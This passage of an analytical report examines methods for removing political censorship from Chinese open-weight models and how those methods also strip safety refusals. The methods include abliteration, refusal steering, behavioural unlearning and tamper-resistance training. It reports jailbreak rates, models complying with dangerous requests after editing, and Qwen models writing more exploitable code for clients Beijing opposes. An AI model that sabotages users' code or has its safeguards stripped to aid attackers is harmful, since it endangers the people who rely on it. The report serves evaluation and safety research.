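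Alignment research could also help censors block disguised requests. Coded language easily fools keyword filters, and the model R1-Safe stopped only about 40 percent of such attempts. Researchers work hard on this problem because criminals use the same disguises to get dangerous help. If they publish a method for training models to recognize disguised requests, a censor could use it to block one of the few ways around censorship available to people who can't download and alter a model themselves.

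## The view that the same methods mainly remove safeguards against dangerous use

Abliteration works the same way whatever a model refuses. Arditi and colleagues developed it on requests for dangerous help, and Lin needed only a different list of prompts to apply it to refusals about Chinese politics. One objection to open research is that, whatever these methods do for dissidents, their main effect is to give criminals capable models that no longer refuse their requests.

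### Models shared and sold without safeguards

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. The company's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October, the company took down a version of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

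George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in Barcelona in November that open-weight models are now almost as good as the leading closed ones, and that anyone can have them "with no guardrails". He later called abliterated models "certainly problematic". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that many more people can use a model that someone else has already edited and posted. Models edited to remove state censorship spread in the same way.

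Companies have begun to sell models from which they have removed the refusals. Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, sells one based on GLM-5.3. According to Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company advertises it for offensive cyber work, testing AI agents and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The company told Wright that its models still won't write text depicting child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it alarming that American companies sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

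Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own. They work at Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and they describe Z.ai as having released it without meaningful safeguards. A model this capable is dangerous without refusals, which supports the objection. But GLM-5.3's refusals were already so weak that removing them adds less risk than it would for a well-protected model, and most of the new risk came from the release of the weights.

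There is little evidence of actual harm so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. But a month is a short time, and attackers have no reason to announce which model they used. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly build their services on such models, but nobody has a good measure of how much criminals use them.

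### What the counts leave out

The figure of 6,500 models does not measure how many people made or used them for political questions. Uploaders choose the tags, and "uncensored" can mean that a model will discuss Tiananmen, write malware, give medical advice or write erotic fiction. The company in Palo Alto advertises security work, and it is unknown whether its product answers political questions better than the original GLM-5.3.

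*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), an earlier and more careful count, has the same gap. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions that suggest someone has weakened a model's restrictions. By 9 September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories, each usually holding one model, from 1,303 accounts. Sokhansanj used many more search terms than the count a year later, so the drop between the two does not mean that such models have become rarer. The extra terms included "decensor", which could pick up political projects, and "roleplay", which picks up models for writing fiction.

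Counting repositories also overstates the number of distinct models. One account hosted 1,593 of the repositories, or 18.5 percent, and some of the busiest accounts convert models into formats that suit ordinary computers, so a single edited model can appear several times. Download counts are an equally poor guide to the number of users, because Hugging Face counts another download whenever someone fetches the same model onto a new machine. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary small model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million by itself.

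Chinese models make up a growing share of the models people modify. Qwen models accounted for 16.6 percent of the repositories before March 2025 and 32.1 percent afterward. More of the modified models therefore started out with political censorship, but Sokhansanj attributes the increase to Qwen's popularity, support for many languages and good documentation.

Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. GPT-5 classified the replies, and its compliance labels matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7 percent of a sample of 300. This is good evidence that the edits remove safety refusals. However, Sokhansanj designed the prompts to reflect official rules that included China's regulations on generative AI, and readers elsewhere may want some replies that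 those regulations treat as unsafe.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply "an answering machine". He attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article. The summary also reports that Woodward accepts that security professionals can use such models for defence. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, since nobody can recall a model after its release. None of them offers figures on what users ask.

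Without such figures, nobody can settle whether the methods "mainly" remove safeguards by counting models. A general edit removes both political and safety refusals, so dissidents and criminals can use the same edited model. The objection would be much weaker if developers could remove political refusals and leave safety refusals in place. Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 came close to this, but it required retraining on 460,000 examples, and the dispute is about less demanding methods.

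### Telling one kind of refusal from the other

Anyone who wants to remove only political refusals first has to decide which refusals are political. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) treat censorship as a subset of refusals and propose ways to identify it. They assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half of them from tweets that Twitter had removed under its own rules or at a government's request. The other half started as prompts about China, which the researchers adapted to other countries while keeping the theme. Qwen 2.5 32B refused a question about China but answered one about France, and safety can hardly explain a refusal that depends on the country.

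Their first test strips a prompt of its political intent. It replaces the prompt with a bland question, asking whether the model can answer questions about the topics involved. If the model refuses even that, Yadav and colleagues count the refusal as censorship. They then compute how many refusals disappeared:

S = 1 − R_c / R_r

R_r is the refusal rate on the original prompts, and R_c is the refusal rate on the bland versions. If a model refuses 40 percent of the originals and 10 percent of the bland versions, S is 0.75. By this standard, most of the seven models tested censored something, and five of the seven were Western. But a model can answer that it can discuss a topic and still refuse the real question, so the test could miss a lot of censorship.

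In the second test, Yadav and colleagues took 150 harmful prompts about cultural taboos and 150 political ones, and erased the differences between the two sets from the model's activations until a classifier could tell them apart no better than chance. If the model then answers a prompt it used to refuse, it probably refused because of the politics, whereas if it still refuses, the reason is probably the harm. This inference is sound only if the two sets are about equally harmful. Otherwise, the erasure also removes some information about harm.

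*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) deals with that problem by pairing political prompts with non-political harmful ones of similar severity. It compares Chinese and American models on both:

β₁ = (Chinese − American refusals, political) − (Chinese − American refusals, other harmful)

Suppose Chinese models refused 60 percent of the political prompts and 50 percent of the other harmful prompts, while American models refused 20 and 45 percent. Then β₁ is the 40-point gap on political prompts minus the 5-point gap on the others, or 35 points. The subtraction cancels any general tendency of Chinese models to refuse more. A large β₁ would show that developers trained the two kinds of refusal to different degrees, but only an experiment on the model itself could show whether one can be removed without disturbing the other.

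### Removing only the political refusals

The most direct experiment is *Refusal Steering*, the December 2025 study by Iker García-Ferrero, David Montero and Roman Orus of Multiverse Computing, a company that sells modified models. They steered three Qwen models away from political refusals, then checked whether the models still refused dangerous requests.

The first step was to replace the usual search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which checked whether each reply was a refusal. Its instructions describe 12 kinds of refusal, including moral lectures, pretended ignorance and praise for the government in place of an answer. In one example, a model asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989 describes the lanterns and dumpling stalls at that year's Lunar New Year celebrations and never mentions the protests.

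The target model wrote five answers to each prompt. The judge marked each one as a refusal or a genuine answer, and the researchers combined the marks into a score between −1 and 1, much as Cyberey and Evans had done. A prompt counted as refused if it scored above zero. But according to the paper, the model produced its answers by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next fragment of text. That should give the same answer five times, in which case a score between the extremes would mostly reflect inconsistent marking by the judge.

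The paper gives no figures for how well the judge agrees with people. Frank found that AI judges detected political evasion two to three times as often as human raters, and one of those judges was the larger model in the same GPT-OSS family. The political refusal rates may therefore be too high both before and after steering, though a very large fall would still be real.

The researchers then corrected the direction for how much ordinary prompts vary. In the earlier example, with differences of (3, 3) and variances of 9 and 1, the difference of averages scaled to length 1 is (0.71, 0.71), and the corrected direction is roughly (0.11, 0.99).

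The corrected direction separates the groups better relative to the ordinary spread, measured as a standard deviation. Along the simple direction, the group averages are 4.2 apart and answered prompts have a spread of 2.2, so the gap is 1.9 times the spread. Along the corrected direction, the gap is only 3.3, but the spread is about 1.05, so the ratio is 3.2. Subtracting the corrected direction also barely changes the first number, which probably carries information about other things.

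The full method combines this correction with the weighting and neutral point that Cyberey and Evans introduced. An automatic search then chose how strongly to steer the model and at how many layers. Among the settings that removed enough refusals, it picked the one that least changed how likely the model was to give its usual answers in 128 ordinary conversations. The search did not test dangerous requests, so it did not directly protect safety refusals.

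The political test had 340 questions about China, and the safety test had 100 dangerous requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The researchers used three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Each cell shows the result before and after steering with the full method and the larger of the two prompt sets.

| Model | Political questions refused (%) | Dangerous requests refused (%) | MMLU-Pro engineering (%) | MMLU-Pro health (%) | MMLU-Pro philosophy (%) |
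|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92.35 → 23.82 | 99 → 99 | 76.88 → 67.70 | 75.06 → 75.31 | 72.95 → 69.54 |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 81.47 → 34.71 | 98 → 78 | 66.77 → 66.15 | 67.11 → 67.48 | 55.31 → 57.11 |
| 4 billion parameters, no reasoning | 89.12 → 32.65 | 99 → 55 | 61.61 → 61.20 | 67.24 → 66.14 | 58.72 → 59.32 |

The result for the 80-billion-parameter model is the best published evidence that a method requiring little compute can remove political refusals and leave safety refusals in place. The method was much less selective in the smaller models, and the one without reasoning complied with 45 dangerous requests after steering, compared with 1 before.

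The selective edit, which preserved safety refusals, lowered the large model's engineering score by 9 points and its philosophy score by more than 3, while its school mathematics and programming scores changed by less than 2. The paper does not explain the loss in engineering. All eight combinations of method and prompts that the researchers tried on this model lowered the engineering score, and the selective edit lowered it most. A user who wants an engineering assistant that will also discuss Chinese politics might do better with a less selective edit, which could give developers a reason not to choose the safer one.

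### How firm the 99 percent is

With only 100 requests, a score of 99 is compatible with a true rate of about 95 percent, which would still be far above the rates for the small models. More concerning, the other seven combinations left safety refusals at between 81 and 92 percent in the same 80-billion-parameter model. On the larger set of prompts, weighting alone cut political refusals to 33.7 percent but also cut safety refusals to 84 percent. The variance correction alone left political refusals at 67.1 percent and still lowered safety refusals by 12 points. The researchers chose the best combination from these same results, so it needs a second test on fresh requests.

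It is also unclear how many dangerous requests the larger set contains, and on which side of the comparison they were placed. The paper reports 1,497 politically sensitive prompts and 3,712 ordinary ones, and says the researchers merged in dangerous requests from earlier collections, but its total of 5,209 is the sum of the first two numbers alone. If the calculation treated the dangerous requests as refused prompts, the direction should have captured safety refusals too, and subtracting it should have weakened those refusals.

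The judge's rules could also inflate the safety score because they count garbled text as a refusal, so a model that broke down when asked for something dangerous would look safe. This probably matters little, because the model scored well elsewhere. The study also does not report what happens when users disguise dangerous requests, which is a larger omission. A steered model might refuse plain requests as reliably as before and still be easier to trick.

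### Does selective removal need a large model?

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus believe that the 80-billion-parameter model is large enough to represent different kinds of refusal separately, so steering can change one kind without changing another. They suggest that small models represent all refusals similarly. If so, this matters in practice, because most people can run only small models.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. The large model is a mixture of experts, which sends each fragment of text through only a few of its many parts. About 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters are active at a time, fewer than in the 4-billion-parameter models. The two small models are the same size, yet one kept 78 percent of its safety refusals and the other 55, so reasoning or some other difference in training must also matter. The settings found by the search also differed,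 with gentle pushes at many layers for the large model and stronger pushes at a few layers for the small ones. A concentrated push might do more unintended damage in a model of any size.

Frank, however, found political and safety directions almost at right angles in models that all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, which suggests that a small model can represent the two separately. But if those directions distinguish only the subjects and not the refusals, a direction computed from refusals, like the one in *Refusal Steering*, could still affect both kinds of refusal.

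Frank's models are also poorly suited to testing for selective removal, because they rarely refuse openly. In one test with 120 sensitive prompts on 15 political topics, Frank recorded nine refusals, eight of them to the eight prompts about Tiananmen. The Multiverse judge counted propaganda and evasion as refusals, so the two studies partly measure different behaviours, which may be why the Multiverse rates for small models are above 80 percent.

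A proper test of the size explanation would use models of several sizes from one family, with the same training and architecture. In each model, researchers would compute one direction from political refusals and another from safety refusals, then measure the angle between them. They would then steer every model until its political refusals had fallen by the same amount and compare how many safety refusals remained. If the size explanation is right, the angle and the share of safety refusals that remain should both increase as the models get larger. Researchers could repeat the test with a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary model of equal total size to see whether architecture matters. The safety test should use many more than 100 requests, including disguised ones.

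Until someone tests whether decensoring a small model also weakens its safety refusals, developers should assume that it does. For the largest models, there is one good result and seven mediocre ones.

### The defence that the methods were already public

*Refusal Steering* acknowledges in its ethics statement that others could adapt the technique to disable safety refusals. It argues that published methods can already do this, that people can already download models without safeguards, and that the paper adds no fundamentally new knowledge for making dangerous models.

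Methods for removing safeguards were available before *Refusal Steering* appeared. Arditi and colleagues published abliteration in 2024, and fine-tuning offered another route. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safety protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's count were all online three months before *Refusal Steering*. The paper mainly adds a way to remove some refusals while keeping others, which is of little use to a criminal. Someone who wants a model to help with ransomware has no reason to preserve its other safety refusals, and an ordinary abliterated model would suit them better.

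Some parts of the paper are less specific to politics. The judge removes the need to list refusal phrases for each new model, and the automatic search replaces much of the trial and error. Both save labour for anyone who edits refusals, whatever the purpose, but they probably change little because people already post thousands of edited models.

The defence has a limit that the researchers don't discuss. It applies to every paper after the first, so it would excuse a long series of small improvements that together made the methods much better. It also doesn't cover the first paper. Fine-tuning could already strip safeguards in 2024, but Arditi and colleagues made the job cheaper and removed the need for example answers, and one of the labels used to count the 6,500 models is the name of their technique. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He said he would like a middle course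 between models that only the developer controls and models with almost no restrictions, in which researchers study how to customise a model without removing all of its safeguards.

Methods that were harmless in 2024 can also become more dangerous without any new research, because the models improve. Arditi and colleagues tested their edit on models that could not build a cyberattack unaided, and people now apply it to GLM-5.3. Withholding the next study of political refusals would not reduce this danger, but decisions about which weights to release and which edited copies to host could.

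Hosting sites could also treat edits that remove only political censorship differently from edits that also remove safeguards. A model that answers questions about Tiananmen but still refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests poses a different risk from one that answers everything, yet both may be tagged "uncensored". To tell them apart, a site would need uploaders to publish safety test results alongside the political ones. Multiverse Computing published both for its steered models, but Perplexity did not for R1 1776.

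## What a decensored model still hides or distorts

Many tests of decensored models mainly measure how often the model responds. Multiverse Computing (2026), for example, considers the original versions of two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, unreliable for journalism and policy research, and compares the response rates of its uncensored versions with those of models such as Llama 3. But journalists also need the responses to be true, and a model can stop refusing without becoming much more truthful. Political test results would therefore help users of a hosting site only if they measured truthfulness as well as response rates.

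Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 sensitive questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. After an edit, it answers all 100, 45 of them correctly. The model now gives 15 more correct answers, but its wrong or slanted answers, which are harder to spot than refusals, have risen from 10 to 55.

A decensored model can still repeat the official line and have gaps in its knowledge. Censorship can also return when people run the model under different conditions.

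### Official answers without a refusal

*Refusal Steering* reproduces an answer in which an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote that public discourse in China "remains vibrant" and that the government encourages a healthy internet. A count of refusals would miss this answer because it contains no apology or stock refusal phrase.

*What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* suggests why such answers can survive an edit. It describes three separate directions in the middle layers of Qwen3.5-9B. One marks a subject as sensitive to China, another controls whether the model refuses, and the third controls whether it deflects or produces propaganda. Later layers turn the combined signal into text. If this account is right, removing only the refusal direction could turn a refusal into propaganda, because the other two directions still work. Lin's edited Qwen2 behaved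 this way when it stopped refusing a question about the Xinjiang camps and instead called them a lie.

Refusals are also becoming a less reliable sign of how the original models treat sensitive topics. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. Some also criticised the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and named the United Nations among those who had documented the violations. Some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards Beijing than the originals, but Ozerov found that the original lean "can still creep out".

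Ozerov scored each answer from −1 (critical of China) to +1 (favourable), and readers can choose how to count refusals, which can change the result of a before-and-after comparison. A model might refuse 50 of 100 questions, criticise China in 30 answers (−1 each) and favour it in 20 (+1 each). Its average is −0.1 if refusals count as zero, −0.2 if they are left out and +0.4 if they count as favourable. If an edit turned all 50 refusals into propaganda, the average would be +0.4 under every rule. The edit would appear to have made the model worse under the first two rules and to have changed nothing under the third.

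Political slant can also appear in tasks that don't seem political. In some of Ozerov's routine tasks, models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's most recent image model did this too, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models. A test made up only of questions about dissidents and massacres would miss this slant.

### Facts the model may not have

Removing refusals can't restore facts that a company filtered out of the training data. It is hard to tell when this has happened, because a model that never learned a fact can give the same answers as one trained to withhold it. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square", but the study of Qwen3.5-9B concluded that this model keeps the facts and learns to avoid them.

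Asking a decensored model the same question repeatedly can sometimes show whether it knows a fact. One detailed, correct answer is good evidence that it does, but failing to answer is only weak evidence that it doesn't. If the model has a 2 percent chance of revealing the fact each time, ten attempts will all fail about 82 percent of the time, and a hundred will all fail about 13 percent of the time.

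Removing refusals can make gaps in a model's knowledge harder to notice, because some edits also suppress the "I don't know" that a model should give when it lacks a fact. When Joad and colleagues removed a general refusal direction, their models became less likely to decline requests beyond their abilities. A decensored model could then invent an answer about an event missing from its training data.

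The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models* reports on tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which Chinese models gave false information in 66.67 percent of their Mandarin answers. In one case, Qwen reportedly confirmed a rumour that election notices in Taiwan were missing, although the election commission had denied it. The model may have learned the rumour from state media, or it may never have seen the denial. Stopping the model from refusing would not correct the error in either case.

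*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* offers a more useful test for these failures. It uses questions selected because Qwen3-32B produced the most falsehoods on them. Such a set shows whether an edit makes false answers less common, though it would exaggerate how often the model is wrong overall.

### Searching for refusals that nobody listed

A fixed list of questions reveals only the censorship its makers thought of. Rager and colleagues wrote a program, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, that looks for forbidden topics without such a list, a task they call refusal discovery.

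The program starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and writes the opening words of the model's reply or reasoning, so that the model continues with a list of subjects it must avoid. It keeps the first ten entries and discards any that repeat earlier ones. Because a model made to write a list may invent entries, the program checks each new one separately. The model writes six requests about the subject and then responds to them. If it refuses at least half of them, the subject counts as forbidden and can start another round. Another model then groups the results into broader topics.

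Rager and colleagues checked the method on Tulu-3-8B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had published the model's safety training data, which covers 36 topics, so the right answers were known. According to the paper's summary, the crawler found 31 of the 36 topics within 1,000 prompts, but the detailed results add up to 30, which matches the 83 percent the paper also reports. The crawler found all 16 topics that involved harm. Most of those it missed were milder, such as a user sharing a dream or asking for recommendations.

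Asking Tulu directly for a list of forbidden topics found 28 of the 36 and took fewer prompts than the crawler, so the crawler's advantage there was small. The crawler helped much more with DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1 model built on Llama. Asking that model directly failed to reveal the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, while the crawler found refusals in all 11 of the researchers' political categories.

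The crawler detects only refusals, so a model could give the official line on every subject and still appear uncensored. Its results also don't show whether a developer intended a refusal or the model learned it by accident. Rager and colleagues recognise that developers could train models to evade a published test like this one, but they think the gain in public awareness is worth the risk.

### Censorship that returned at lower precision

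Perplexity's own test had found almost no censorship in its 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. Rager and colleagues ran the crawler on the full-precision model and on a quantized copy that stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The 8-bit copy refused questions in ten of the 11 political categories, including Taiwan, human rights and censorship itself. The full-precision model refused none of those ten.

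When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy of Perplexity's retrained model closed its reasoning section at once and wrote that it could not answer. The full-precision model reasoned about the question and then described the protests. By this test, the retraining worked and quantization undid much of it. The paper's introduction mentions the refusals but not the quantization, which could give the impression that the retraining had failed.

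Rager and colleagues found similar censorship when they used R1 1776 through Perplexity's API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was running a quantized version of the model, although the company had evaluated the full-precision version during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no refusals when they tested R1 1776 through the same API, which is consistent with this explanation if they tested it after the fix.

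Rounding offers a partial explanation. Quantization replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size s:

q(w) = s · round(w / s)

Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.01. If retraining raised a weight from 0.421 to 0.424, both values round to 0.42 and the quantized model loses the change. If retraining raised another weight from 0.424 to 0.427, the rounded value goes from 0.42 to 0.43, so a change of 0.003 becomes 0.01. Over billions of weights the two effects should roughly cancel out, so rounding should blur the retraining but not erase it. Rager and colleagues did not test why so much of the censorship returned in the quantized model.

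The evidence comes from one decensored model in one 8-bit format, so it is unclear how common the problem is. But the 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 70 gigabytes for its weights instead of 140, which is a strong reason to use it. Many users may therefore never run the full-precision model that a developer tested.

### Different languages, wording and settings

The same model can also censor more in one language than in another. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarises tests that SpeechMap, a public research project, ran on the Qwen3 generation in May 2025. The open-weight models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese. They also censored it in English, but only in some cases in Finnish. A company that tested an edited model only in Finnish could therefore report very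 little censorship even if the editing had removed little of it.

Ozerov found a similar pattern across English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when he asked in simplified Chinese, but the differences were much larger in Chinese models. Telling a model that a company in the United States was using it generally made its answers less favourable to China. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents usually had the same effect.

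Answers also depend on the form and wording of the question. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what answer the tester expected. Willison noted that Qwen2 called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China" when Lin asked about its political status, but described the island as self-governed since 1949 when Lin asked the model to tell him about Taiwan. Both answers came from the original model, so a tester who used one wording before an edit and the other afterwards could mistake this difference for the effect of the edit.

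### Two companies test their own models

In October 2026, two companies published before-and-after results for Qwen models they had modified. Interpretic AI tested Qwen3.8-27B, and Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder-30B, a programming model. Hirundo had published results for a third model, Qwen3.6-35B, earlier that month. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) also reports those results.

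| Original model | Company | Questions | Censored or slanted before (%) | Censored or slanted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Interpretic | 113 sensitive questions, in Chinese | 86.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Hirundo | 500 questions | 46.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Hirundo | 500 questions | 89.8 | 2.8 |

Interpretic took its questions from Pan and Xu's study of Chinese models. A language model classified 98 of the original model's 113 answers as censored, compared with 4 (3.5 percent) of the modified model's. That drop is too large to be explained by chance alone. But with only 113 questions, the modified model's true censorship rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent.

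The larger uncertainty is how the answers were judged. According to the anoni.net community, Interpretic does not disclose which model was the judge or whether a person checked any of the judge's decisions. Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code. It cautions that a substantive answer may still be wrong. Pan and Xu had scored both refusals and accuracy on the same set of questions, so Interpretic could have checked accuracy too.

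Hirundo uses what it calls behavioural unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove one behaviour from a model while keeping its other abilities. Its test counts bias and propaganda as well as censorship, so it can catch some slanted answers that a count of refusals would miss. But Hirundo wrote the test's 500 questions itself, and a company is likely to use the same idea of censorship in its test as in its training.

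Both companies publish the modified models they measured, and Hirundo also sells evaluation and repair of open-weight models, so both benefit if the measured improvement is large. By 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team. But anyone can download the models, so outsiders could repeat the tests.

### Code for clients Beijing dislikes

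Hirundo also asked whether political training affects the security of the code that Qwen3-Coder writes. Others had found signs that it might. CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2 percent of the time when a request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19 percent otherwise. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes a later test, in which the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American one. The prompts were written as if by developers working for different countries' contractors. Three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told that it was for the US government, according to Luria.

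Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same small web service, with user registration, login and storage for private text. Only the client named in the hidden instructions changed. Each model built 190 apps for each named client and 380 for neutral ones, including a football fan club. Hirundo then attacked the finished apps with ready-made exploits from a public benchmark. It counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack worked, a stricter standard than finding code that looks unsafe.

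| Flaw | Client Beijing might oppose | Comparison client | Relative increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable by at least one attack | US defence contractor: 70% | Chinese defence contractor: 59% | 19 |
| Any user can read everyone's private data | Hong Kong democracy group: nearly half | Neutral client: about a third | 28 |
| Exploitable, after an instruction to write secure code | US defence contractor: 74% | Neutral client: 59% | 27 |

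Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that none of the three gaps is due to chance, but the comparison client varies between rows. Four kinds of client and two kinds of flaw allow 12 comparisons, even before counting the security instruction, so the tests need to account for the number of possible comparisons. Hirundo also chose the task with the clearest gap in a small trial of 11, so the effect on most programming work is probably smaller.

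After Hirundo's treatment, all three gaps were too small to be statistically significant, but another gap remained between the US contractor and the neutral client. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the model now responds to the type of organisation and no longer to the country. That is plausible, since the gap might have more to do with defence work than with China, but a customer building software for a US contractor would still have reason to worry.

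Luria writes that the experiment proves the weakness is in the model's weights. Hirundo ran the model itself, so no filter on a Chinese company's service could have changed the code. Showing that political training caused the weakness is harder, because extra training of any kind might have changed how the model writes code for different clients. A useful control would be a copy of Qwen3-Coder given the same amount of training on an unrelated subject. If its gaps disappeared too, removing the political slant would not explain the change. Hirundo accepts that its study can't show whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

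### Restrictions that pass into new models

Developers often retrain Chinese models for non-political purposes, and the restrictions can survive. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found that some Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards.

A more recent example is Perplexity's "decision models", which are built on Qwen. These models score whether an AI system should allow a request, and don't write answers themselves. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's test of these and similar models on 496 pairs of requests. Each pair had one request about China and one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. On a scale of 0 to 100, Perplexity's larger model rated the requests about China 16 points more worthy of restriction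 on average. The gap for a decision model from OpenAI was −0.2 points.

Hirundo's patch reduced Perplexity's gap to 4.8 points. In the 16 models that started with a substantial gap, it removed 46 to 82 percent of it. The largest remaining gap was 9.7 points. Hirundo was again testing its own product, but using paired requests is a good design because a model that is cautious about every protest would restrict its answers to both requests in a pair, so the difference isolates caution about China.

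### What a sound test would include

Testers should measure accuracy first, using questions with documented answers and reporting how many replies are correct, wrong, evasive or refused before and after the edit. Questions about values need separate treatment because they have no answer key. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes how Nous Research retrained Qwen3.8-27B "to reinforce Western values" and measured the change with 803 prompts in seven categories of values. A model can move towards Western values without getting more facts right. Ozerov likewise defines a favourable description of the Chinese government from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so a lower score on his scale doesn't mean a model is more truthful. Nous did publish its training data and test along with the weights, so outsiders can check the training examples for a new slant, which they can't do for R1 1776.

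Testers should ask the same questions in Chinese, in English and in at least one language that the model's developers probably paid less attention to. They should test both the full-precision model and the quantized copies that people download. Putting 113 questions to the decensored and original models in three languages and at two levels of precision would produce 1,356 answers per round. Testers should run several rounds, since a model may answer correctly once and refuse the next time.

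Few testers can afford to have experts read all of that, so an AI judge will probably do most of the work. People with no stake in the result should then mark a random sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Their marks make it possible to correct the judge's figures:

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

In this formula, q is the share of answers the judge flags, d is the share of slanted answers it flags, f is the share of good answers it flags, and p is the corrected estimate of the share of answers that are slanted. If a judge flags 3.5 percent of answers, never flags a good one and misses half the slanted ones, then 7 percent of answers are slanted.

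Testers need to check a sample of the judge's verdicts for the original model and another for the modified one. The judge may recognise a flat refusal from the original but miss a well-written half-truth from the modified version. Applying one error rate to both would make the edit look more successful than it was.

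## Whether censors can build models that resist decensoring

People who remove censorship have an advantage because they can change a model after its developer has released it. A developer that expects this could train the model to resist such changes. Safety researchers study tamper resistance, the degree to which a trained behaviour survives later attempts to remove it, to keep open-weight models from helping terrorists and criminals. A censor could use their work to make refusals harder to remove, or to keep forbidden facts out of the training data so that the model can't supply them even after it stops refusing.

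### Training against simulated attacks

One early method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). Most safety training adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well when the developer releases it. TAR adjusts them so that it would still behave well after someone else had fine-tuned it. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, measures how much of the unwanted behaviour has returned, and changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Training reduces this sum:

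λ₁ · T(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is those weights after the simulated fine-tuning. T is high when the attack has worked, and R is high when the model has lost ordinary abilities. The two λs set how much T and R matter.

The model's resistance depended heavily on its training objective. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained it to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, it resisted only the first few steps of the simulated attack, but it resisted the entire attack when they trained it to stay uncertain about the next word.

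"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The test questions covered expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Each had four answer choices, so guessing would score 25 percent.

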